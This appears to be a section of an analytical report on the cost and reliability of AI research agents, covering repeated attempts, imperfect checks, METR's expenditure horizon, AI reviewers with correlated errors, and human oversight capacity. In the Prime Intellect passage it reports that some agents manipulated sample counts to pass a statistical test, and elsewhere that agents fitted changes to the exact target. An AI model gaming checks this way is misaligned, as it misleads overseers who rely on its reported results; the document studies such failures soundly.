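### Human researchers make the same mistakes

People wrote the 329 papers with leakage and introduced most of the silent bugs in software libraries. Effective research labor is measured against the work of competent people, so errors that people would also have made do not reduce it. If human experiments had a false-positive rate of 10%, 47% of the gains they reported would be real. If agents' experiments had a rate of 15%, 37% would be real, and only the difference of 10 percentage points would count against the agents.

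Nobody knows how large the difference is. Zhang and colleagues compared agents' papers with human papers using only the manuscripts, and checked the underlying files only for the agents' papers. Meng and colleagues did not audit any human papers. Some human researchers would probably have failed the same audits, and a well-organized system of agents might do better than those researchers.

Agents may still be more dangerous than human researchers at the same error rate, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a researcher makes a particular mistake in 10% of experiments. If a colleague with the same error rate repeats the experiment independently, both make the mistake 1% of the time. If two copies of a model share the tendency that causes it, both could make it up to 10% of the time, and comparing their results would not expose it. An AI reviewer may miss the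 mistake for the same reason.

One system that Meng and colleagues audited drew some of its references from a shared file that listed a real paper under the wrong title. The same false reference appeared in all three of the system's papers on one task. Once someone notices a shared mistake, though, a single correction can fix it for every copy.

Running more experiments can lead to fewer confirmed improvements, even if agents make no more mistakes than people and make them independently. Suppose agents allow the laboratory to test 1,000 ideas instead of 100, but the additional ideas are worse and only 20 of the 1,000 work. With the original tests, the laboratory reports 16 real gains instead of 8, along with 49 false ones instead of 4.5. If it can run only 12 large trials and chooses among the reported gains at random, it will confirm about three real improvements, compared with nearly eight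 if it had tested only 100 ideas.

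## Buying reliability with repeated attempts

Agents can attempt the same task many times, and the laboratory can keep one of the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Benchmark reports often call this pass@k. In the invented laboratory, where p = 0.7, coverage is 91% with two attempts and 97% with three. Even at p = 0.1, 22 attempts would bring coverage to 90%.

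But coverage counts a task as solved even if nobody knows which attempt is correct. A researcher who picked one of three results at random would be right only 70% of the time. A researcher who checked them in turn and stopped at the first correct one would need 1.39 checks on average, or 0.95 hours per task including one set of instructions. Retrying one attempt at a time takes 0.96 hours if researchers reuse their instructions. Running the attempts side by side therefore shortens the wait but saves almost no human time unless the laboratory has some other way to find the correct result.

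### Ways to pick an attempt

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that more attempts can raise coverage much more than they improve selection. They had language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. On a set of mathematics problems, one small model's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The best automatic method they tested for choosing among the answers picked a correct one for 40.5% of problems with 100 attempts and only 41.4% with 10,000.

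Automatic tests did much better, because they can identify a correct solution even if it appears only once in hundreds of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with tests, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

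These tests also had faults. When Brown and colleagues reran the tests on the same solution, the results were inconsistent for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems. An unreliable solution can pass such a test by luck, and each further attempt adds another chance of this happening. In a set of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35.

Where no tests exist, the laboratory can have a second model score the attempts and keep the one with the highest score. More attempts produce more correct answers, but also more wrong answers that the second model scores highly. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the results of this method stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

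Majority voting, which keeps the most common answer, stopped improving at about the same point. It can't find a correct answer that the model gives only rarely. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new training schedule helped, a vote among three attempts raises the chance of being right from 70% to 78%. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers the chance to 35%. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, and two research reports seldom match word for word.

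MAKER, a system that Meyerson and colleagues presented in 2025, holds a vote at every small step of a task. The model proposes the next step several times, and the system takes the first proposal to get a set number of votes, m, ahead of any other. If a proposal is right with probability q, and all wrong proposals agree with one another, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − q) / q)^m)

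With q = 0.99 and m = 3, a wrong step wins about once in a million votes. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would complete a 1,000-step task 0.004% of the time without voting and 99.9% of the time with it. Voting takes about three times as many model calls. MAKER made no errors in solving a version of the Towers of Hanoi disk-moving puzzle that takes more than a million moves.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because each move has one right answer and the model usually finds it. If the model is right only 40% of the time at some step, voting with m = 3 lowers its accuracy there to 23%, and one such step is enough to ruin the task. Much of research also consists of choices, such as which baseline to use, that do not divide into small steps with a single right answer.

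### The limit set by an imperfect check

A laboratory might hope to make up for unreliable agents by having them try until a check accepts something. Suppose the check accepts right outputs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and let R be the chance that the output it finally accepts is right. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p × a, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × b. Otherwise the process starts over with the same chance R:

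R = p × a + (1 − p × a − (1 − p) × b) × R

R = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the result. The table gives R for checks that accept every right output (a = 1).

| Success probability p | Check accepts 50% of wrong outputs | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 82% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped to improve weak models by sampling from them more. They pointed out that the usual checks for code and reasoning, such as unit tests and judgments by language models, accept some wrong solutions. By the formula, if a check accepts 10% of wrong outputs, a model with p = 0.1 never exceeds 53% reliability, which is still worse than a single unchecked attempt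 by a model with p = 0.7.

Repetition also turns visible failures into silent errors. With p = 0.1 and b = 0.1, a single attempt produces an accepted right result on 10% of tasks, an accepted wrong result on 9%, and no accepted result on the other 81%. If the agents keep trying until the check accepts something, 53% of tasks end with a right result and 47% with a wrong result that people believe.

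Real tests can be much weaker than one that accepts 10% of wrong outputs. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI solutions that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. If 60% of attempts pass, and the tests accept every usable solution, then 30% of attempts are usable and the tests accept 43% of the unusable ones. Retrying until the tests pass would give the laboratory more passing solutions, but half of them would still be unusable.

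A better check raises the limit. Adding a second check that also accepts 10% of wrong outputs would lower b to 1%, and R at p = 0.1 would rise from 53% to 92%. This works only if the two checks miss different errors, which is doubtful when the reviewers are similar models.

### Tasks that fail every time

The coverage formula uses the same p for every task, but p usually varies. Suppose each attempt by an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of a laboratory's tasks and never succeeds on the other half. The average success rate is 45%. If every task had p = 0.45, five attempts would solve 95% of them, but here no number of attempts can solve more than 50%.

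Measured results lie between these extremes. If the DeepSeek model had had the same 15.9% chance of solving each problem in SWE-bench Lite, it would have solved 58% of them with five attempts and practically all with 250. It actually solved about 30% and 56%. In the records that Huang analyzed, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate only from about 60% to 70%. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the rate would have reached 97%.

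An imperfect check does more harm when tasks differ this much, because repeated attempts go mostly to tasks the agent cannot do. With the same half-and-half mixture and a check that accepts every right output and 10% of wrong ones, the first attempt at 100 tasks yields 45 accepted right results and 5.5 accepted wrong ones. A second attempt at the tasks without an accepted result adds about 4 right results and 4.5 wrong ones, and a third adds 0.4 right and 4 wrong. With no limit on attempts, the laboratory eventually accepts 49 right results and 51 wrong ones.

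The limit in the table therefore holds for tasks of equal difficulty. When tasks differ in difficulty, each further round lowers the share of accepted results that are right. Since a silent error can do many times as much harm as a visible failure, the laboratory in this example might do best to stop after one attempt and give the remaining tasks to people.

### Keeping the luckiest result

When attempts produce scores, such as a training time or a model's loss (its average prediction error), repetition can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose an agent tries k changes, none of which has any effect, and keeps the one with the best score. If the scores vary by chance with standard deviation σ, the best will look better than the average by about 1.5σ with 10 changes, 2.5σ with 100 and 3.2σ with 1,000.

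In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project from March 2026, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model in two days and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the adjustments real. But Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that the changes that worked included new random seeds, which can improve a score without improving the method.

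The remedy is to run the winner again with fresh seeds. Its average will fall back toward its true value. This takes little compute compared with the search. For example, eight more runs after a search of 100 runs add only 8%.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power, describes a stricter safeguard. The company had agents improve a training method, and a fixed program trained every claimed record eight times on seeds the agents could not change. The target loss was 3.28, but the average had to be below 3.27859, which makes the chance of passing by luck about one in a thousand. In earlier runs, some agents had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test. Luck can still produce a false record under the stricter rule if agents make enough claims, since 100 useless changes that leave the loss at 3.28 would have about a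 10% chance of producing at least one.

Published successes go through a similar selection. METR counted four records in the NanoGPT speedrun that credit both an AI agent and a person. The contest's history does not show how many attempts failed before those records or how much computing power the agents used, so we cannot calculate the cost per success from it.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that includes the cost of failed attempts. It is the budget with which an agent and a person would each improve a given result by the same amount. The agent achieves more per dollar than the person below that budget and less above it.

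METR estimated it for the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what people achieve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These records improved the speed by 9.8% in total and took about 140 hours, most of which went to ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind each record, then raised its estimates based on the interviews. The result was about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure leaves out computing costs, which were small. One contributor spent about $3,000 over 18 records, or less than $170 each. The figure also leaves out the research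 that contributors took from published papers, which may be a larger omission.

METR then gave six models the training code from record 78, set in March 2026, and let each spend up to about $10,000 over five days. The agents could use 32 H100 chips for their experiments and score their solutions any number of times. Afterward, METR reran each solution at least 40 times if the agent had claimed progress.

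The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labor would have bought a 4% improvement.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to merge, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, which people could have achieved for about $2,250 and $1,250. The maintainer especially liked GPT-5.5's change to how the program loads its training data. Most of the other ideas adjusted settings in ways unlikely to help other models. The maintainer rejected several that were fitted too closely to the exact target, such as one that shut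 off part of the training just before the finish.

The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost, as METR's own calculations show:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The ranking of the two models also reverses in the first row. The measured improvements of 1.5% and 1% are firmer results because they don't depend on that assumption.

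Most of the agents' money went to experiments, so repeated attempts can be expensive even when tokens are cheap. Suppose an attempt in the invented laboratory costs $15 for running the agent and $60 for experiments. Running three attempts at once costs $225. Running up to three, one at a time, and stopping after the first success costs $104 on average if the check is perfect. The second method is slower, but a laboratory short of chips would have good reason to accept it.

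### Why a second run finds less

If an agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget, it might seem that running it twice would give twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model explains why it usually doesn't. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree, and an agent can reach only the lower ones. People can reach all of them but pick more slowly. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the money spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples:

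apples left = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

The first term covers the tasks the agent can do, which agents and people both work on. The second covers the harder tasks, which only people can do.

Suppose 40% of improvements are within the agent's reach, and r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1 per $1,000 spent. The agent finds 25% of all improvements with the first $1,000, another 9% with the second and another 3% with the third. The table compares spending only on the agent with spending only on people and with the best division of the money between them.

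| Budget | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone | Found with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% | 71% |

The agent's expenditure horizon in this example is about $5,100, where the first two columns cross. But the laboratory should stop spending on the agent much earlier, once another dollar would find more if spent on people. Cunningham and Shetty's formula for that point is

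(1 / r_A) × ln(λ × (r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) × r_H))

which gives about $1,800 here. The expenditure horizon compares two ways of spending a whole budget, so it's higher than the amount a laboratory should actually spend on the agent.

The out-of-reach apples correspond to the tasks with p = 0 in the earlier example. A second copy of the same agent has the same reach, so it mostly looks for apples the first has already picked. A better AI model can reach higher, and Cunningham and Shetty expect each new one to bring a jump in progress, followed by diminishing returns. In their theoretical model, an agent finds fewer apples if people have already worked on the problem, because fewer low ones remain. But fewer apples are left on the tree in the end than if the agent had started on an untouched problem, because people have already picked some that it can't reach.

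METR's results only partly fit this picture. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving early, as the model predicts for agents with a short reach. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, however, each doubling of spending added a roughly similar gain, even when spending was well into the thousands of dollars. Their returns diminished sharply but showed no fixed ceiling. The model also leaves out the possibility that one discovery enables others, and it assumes that agents and people work separately. People who direct agents well might do better than either alone, but METR did not test this.

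### Results with later models

METR's runs left out Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* points out. Prime Intellect included all three among the 18 models it tested in 153 runs in August 2026, but it used a different version of the speedrun. That version counts training steps instead of time, and agents can improve little besides the optimizer, the part of the training code that updates the model. The starting method needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

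Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of that gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over roughly the next week, so it kept improving, but more slowly.

Prime Intellect found that most models had similar ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The better models ran their experiments differently, testing borderline results on several seeds and later returning to ideas they had rejected. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after a single run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Repeated attempts therefore help an agent that learns from each one more than the coverage formula would suggest, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent.

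These results do not give an expenditure horizon, because Prime Intellect measured neither human costs nor agents' costs in dollars. Its agents also started well behind the human record, without internet access, and much of their progress repeated ideas already in the literature. METR's agents started close to the record and had to find improvements that people had missed, which is harder.

The reported runs also account for only part of the cost. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point. If results are roughly normally distributed, the best of three would be about 40 steps ahead of the average run. The records are still valid, but a laboratory that wanted to match them would have to pay for the discarded runs too. Fable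 5's best run alone used eight H200 chips for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 chip-hours.

Extending a record took far more computing power. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using around 14,000 H200-hours. The best result lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or about 7,000 H200-hours for each percent of improvement.

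## Using AI systems to check AI work

Repeated attempts are only as useful as the check that chooses among them, and in the hypothetical laboratory each check takes half an hour of a researcher's time. An AI reviewer could read the same output for a few dollars at most. The researcher time this saves depends on which errors the reviewer misses and how often it flags correct work as wrong.

### When judging is easier than producing

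Some results, such as a faster version of a program, take far less work to check than to find. An AI reviewer can rerun calculations and read every line of code and every log, while a busy researcher would read only a sample.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and gave the copies to 12 AI reviewers. A review typically took no more than 24 minutes and cost at most about $2.40, compared with $75 for half an hour of a researcher's time.

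Being able to run code helped the reviewer only when its instructions led it to do so. With detailed instructions, the coding agent Claude Code wrote and ran 21 scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the planted numerical errors. The same model with the same instructions but no tools found 79%. When given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code ran no code and found 42%.

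Judging work is not easier when the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer with no outside specification can only check code against itself, not against what its author wanted. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found signs of this in short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. Three groups of AI auditors never flagged 57 of 110 such programs. For 44 of the 57, two AI raters judged that the specification did not settle what the program should do.

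Missing information is also hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. Seven errors went undetected by every AI system, and all seven were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. An agent that reports only the best of six runs creates the same problem for a reviewer who sees only its report. Access to the logs and code helps. Dong notes that Luo and colleagues' AI auditor found far more faults in AI-generated research when it had these as well as the paper.

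Judging conceptual work, explanations of surprising results and the choice of experiments can take as much understanding as producing them. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, significance, missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because these usually have no agreed right answer. Their detection rates therefore do not cover weak tests and overly general conclusions, the flaws for which human reviewers rejected both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

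### Errors that two reviewers share

A second reviewer helps to the extent that it catches what the first one missed:

share of errors that pass both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 18% (0.3 × 0.6) get past both, twice as many.

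The 60% figure is realistic. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, their own system, which combines models from three companies, missed 29% of the errors, and Claude Code with detailed instructions missed 39%. If these misses were independent, both systems would miss about 11% of the errors. They measured a correlation of 0.27 between the two systems' detections, which implies that both missed about 17%, so Claude Code missed roughly 59% of the errors that the other system missed. On numerical errors, the two systems' detections were almost independent, and together they would have missed only about 2%.

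Systems in larger panels also miss some of the same errors. If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, the chance of an error escaping all of them would have been about one in 6,500, but all 11 missed seven of the 100 errors. Pooling was still worthwhile, since the best single system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, which is a problem for a laboratory that wants to use its best models as reviewers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got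 a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

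People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of the same papers flagged largely different paragraphs. These results suggest that a person is usually a more independent second reviewer than another model, although some of the evidence comes from forecasts and multiple-choice questions rather than research reviews.

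If the second reviewer has to be a model, it should probably be a different model from the one that did the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so that model may just have been the better reviewer.

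An ordinary program can be a more independent second check than any model. Dong planted faults in 140 small data tables. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the tables, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Both missed the same 28, close to the 26 expected if their misses were independent. The auditor flagged none of the tables with duplicated rows, a common cause of data leakage that a few lines of code can detect. But the program missed some mixed units and swapped columns that the auditor flagged because the values made no physical sense.

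### Models that favor their own work

A model that reviews its own work may also rate it too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge it tested ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges ranked them. Revealing which model had written each answer changed this preference by only about 8%.

Other evidence is less clear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which writing style could not reveal the author. The judges' preference for their own work disappeared when they were not told whose work they were scoring. With labels added, they gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as someone else's, whether or not the label was true.

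An AI reviewer can appear to favor another model's work because the two make the same errors. When a model marks answers by comparing them with its own, it counts a wrong answer as right if it made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the same company. A laboratory can easily reduce both favoritism and shared errors by hiding who did the work and using another company's model as the reviewer, but neither step makes the reviewer independent.

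### AI reviewers in use

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of model-written code. According to Dong's summary of the results, the models caught more bugs than people working without them, but also reported some bugs that did not exist.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective analysis which found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. These bugs had already escaped the engineers and checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than average. If the earlier checks let through 30% of all bugs and the AI reviewer caught a third of those, 20% would still get through.

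The analysis covers bugs that caused trouble for users. A bug that slightly lowers an experiment's score causes no such trouble, so the result may not apply to research code.

Anthropic also sells a version of its code reviewer. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code* reports that the share of Anthropic's code changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the company adopted the reviewer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says the company's engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings may be higher, because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

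### Detection rates and false alarms

Recent tests of AI checkers on papers, code and data found very different rates of false alarms. Some tests report the share of flags that were wrong, and others report the share of correct work that the checker flagged. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which is included in the table, tested an AI checker on published AI papers.

| Test | Work reviewed | Errors found | False alarms |
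|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | Machine-learning papers | 81% | 13% of flags |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro with one sentence of instructions | Machine-learning papers | 11% | 3.5% of flags |
| Litvak, GPT-5.5 | Psychology papers | 71% | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | Published AI papers | 60% | 17% of flags |
| Dong, eight readings | Short programs that passed visible tests | 30% | 16% of correct programs |
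| Dong, eight readings | Steps of scientific programs | 73% | 36% of correct programs |
| Dong, four readings | Data tables | 46% | 3% of correct tables |

Most of these tests use planted errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers for hardware designs, found that real bugs revealed weaknesses in the reviewers that artificial bugs did not. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes an AI-based tool for finding methodological mistakes in scientific code. The tool was 97.7% accurate on prepared test files and 62% accurate on code from published papers.

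A strict reviewer can catch almost every defect and still be impractical because it also rejects sound work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes checks that stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, but the reviewing models also falsely rejected changes without planted defects 113 times. Each false rejection requires another submission and another review.

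Some objections counted as false alarms turn out to be correct. Most of those 113 objections were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly correct research reports, and eight of the 12 had a real defect that Dong had introduced by accident.

### The human cost of false alarms

Someone has to assess each flag to find out whether it is false. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), developers needed about 10 minutes to assess a warning from a conventional bug-finding program, or about three minutes when a language model explained it. Anthropic's reviewer raises an average of 7.5 issues on code changes of more than 1,000 lines. At three to 10 minutes each, assessing them would take about 23 to 75 minutes.

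Suppose an AI reviewer in the invented laboratory reads 100 outputs, 70 right and 30 wrong, and people check only the ones it flags. The reviewer flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 16% of the right ones. People then check 21 wrong and about 11 right outputs, which takes 16 hours instead of the 50 needed to check all 100. They spend about a third of those 16 hours on false alarms. If the reviewer flagged 36% of the right outputs, checking would take 23 hours, with more than half spent on false alarms.

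In both cases the laboratory also accepts nine wrong results, about 11% of all the results it accepts. With the lower false-alarm rate, AI review saves 34 human hours, or 3.8 hours for each wrong result it lets through. A follow-up attempt takes 0.75 hours of human time, so the saving is gone once about five follow-up attempts build on each wrong result. This calculation assumes that people would have caught all nine. If they would have missed some, AI review compares better with human review.

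A second AI reviewer that misses 60% of the errors the first one missed would reduce the number of wrong results from nine to 5.4. If its false alarms were as frequent as the first reviewer's and independent of them, people would have to check about 45 outputs instead of 32.

### Auditing an AI reviewer

People can estimate how many errors an AI reviewer misses by checking a random sample of the outputs it accepted. The sample has to be random because checking only the outputs that look suspicious would not show the overall error rate.

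If a share q of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no error in n of them is (1 − q)^n. Finding none puts the error rate below q at 95% confidence once this chance is at most 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

| Error rate to rule out | Audited outputs with no error found | Human time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1,500 hours |

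A laboratory therefore needs to audit about 300 outputs and find no errors to conclude that the error rate is below 1%. If it finds one error, it needs to audit 473 outputs to reach the same conclusion, and if it finds two, it needs 628. A reviewer that meets the standard can still fail this test. If 0.5% of the outputs it accepts are wrong, the laboratory has only a 22% chance of finding no errors in 299 audits.

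Measuring a poor reviewer takes less work. In the example where 11% of accepted outputs are wrong, auditing 100 of them would find about 11 errors, enough to put the true rate between roughly 6% and 19%.

### What people still have to do

Small changes to an AI reviewer's standard for accepting work can have large effects. When Dong added one sentence telling an AI auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 defective programs, up from 10. In another test, the auditor at first judged each program against the whole scientific problem, although each program was only one step of it. Rewriting the task around that step reduced the share of correct programs flagged from 69% to 36%, but also reduced the share of defective programs caught from 88% to 73%.

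People have to set the rules for checking research, such as how much tuning a baseline must get, how many random seeds a claimed gain needs, and which results matter enough for a person to check. AI reviewers can then apply those rules to every output. Anthropic says people still have an advantage in several areas, including judging which results to trust.

People also have to audit the AI reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, found that an AI system judging other reviews accepted wrong criticisms as correct and overstated their importance. An AI judge can reduce the number of human audits, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates cannot reduce the human-verified data needed by more than half.

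A laboratory would need to audit each kind of work separately, because an AI reviewer that is reliable on software ports may be poor at judging experiments. Auditing eight kinds of work to the 1% standard would mean checking about 2,400 outputs, which would take about 1,200 human hours. The laboratory would have to repeat at least some of these audits whenever it changed the model that does the work or the model that reviews it. Human auditors also miss errors, and if they catch only 70% of them, 299 audits that find no errors show that the true error rate is below 1.4%, rather than below 1%.

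## How many agents one person can direct

AI reviewers can take over much of the checking, but people still choose the tasks, write the instructions and audit the reviewers. The invented laboratory's 100 researchers each work eight hours a day, so they have 800 hours of attention a day for all their work. If the laboratory's 1,000 agents made all 8,000 attempts, instruction and checking alone would take 6,000 hours.

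### What takes up a researcher's attention

People choose tasks, instruct agents, check results and decide what to do next. While an agent runs, they may also have to answer its questions or correct its mistakes. Someone who directs several agents also loses time switching between them, because they have to recall what each one was doing and why.

So far, agents do little of the choosing about what to pursue. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with its models, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Agents can therefore make choosing harder by adding more options worth considering.

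Agents also free up some attention. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that people could use the time they save to oversee research, but that companies might use it to speed up research instead, which would create more to oversee. The paper recommends that companies record how researchers divide their time. Such records would show how much attention an agent takes, which the figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

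### The fan-out formula

Researchers who studied how one operator could control several robots worked on the same problem in the early 2000s. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, and later Jacob Crandall and co-authors, called the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot works usefully without attention and how much of the operator's time it then needs. The same reasoning gives a person's span, the number of agents they can usefully direct:

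span = 1 + unattended running time / human time per cycle

The 1 is the agent that the person is dealing with at the moment, and the fraction is the number of others that can run meanwhile. In the invented laboratory, an attempt runs for one hour and needs 0.75 hours of human time:

span = 1 + 1 / 0.75 = 2.3 agents

The 100 researchers can therefore keep about 233 of the 1,000 agents in use. Each of those agents completes a cycle every 1.75 hours, or 4.6 cycles a day, so together they make 1,067 attempts a day. Dividing the 800 available hours by 0.75 gives the same number. The other 6,933 possible attempts either never start or run without proper instructions and checks.

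A larger span doesn't necessarily mean more output. If the agents ran at half the speed, each attempt would take two hours and the span would rise to 3.7, but the researchers could still handle only 1,067 attempts a day. To get more done, the laboratory has to reduce the human time each attempt takes or give agents longer tasks that don't need proportionally more human time.

Researchers can easily exceed the laboratory's limit without noticing, because starting an attempt takes half as long as checking one. If they split the day evenly between the two, they start 1,600 attempts and check 800, so the backlog grows by 800 unchecked results a day.

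The formula assumes that tasks are independent, that each takes the same amount of human time, and that the person does nothing except direct agents. It also assumes that switching between agents takes no time and that the person is always free when an agent needs help.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Agents finish at irregular times. Three may finish within ten minutes, followed by an hour in which none does, so results can wait in a queue even if the reviewer has enough time overall. If ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the simplest model in queueing theory gives

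average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

For reviews that take half an hour on average, the waits are:

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Reviews in an eight-hour day | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.5 hours |
| 80% | 12.8 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 14.4 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 15.2 | 9.5 hours |

A reviewer who goes from 80% to 95% busy reviews 2.4 more results a day, but each result waits 7.5 working hours longer. If results arrive at random, the queue grows without limit at 100%, so the laboratory can't sustain 1,067 attempts a day. If it kept its researchers 80% busy, it could handle 853.

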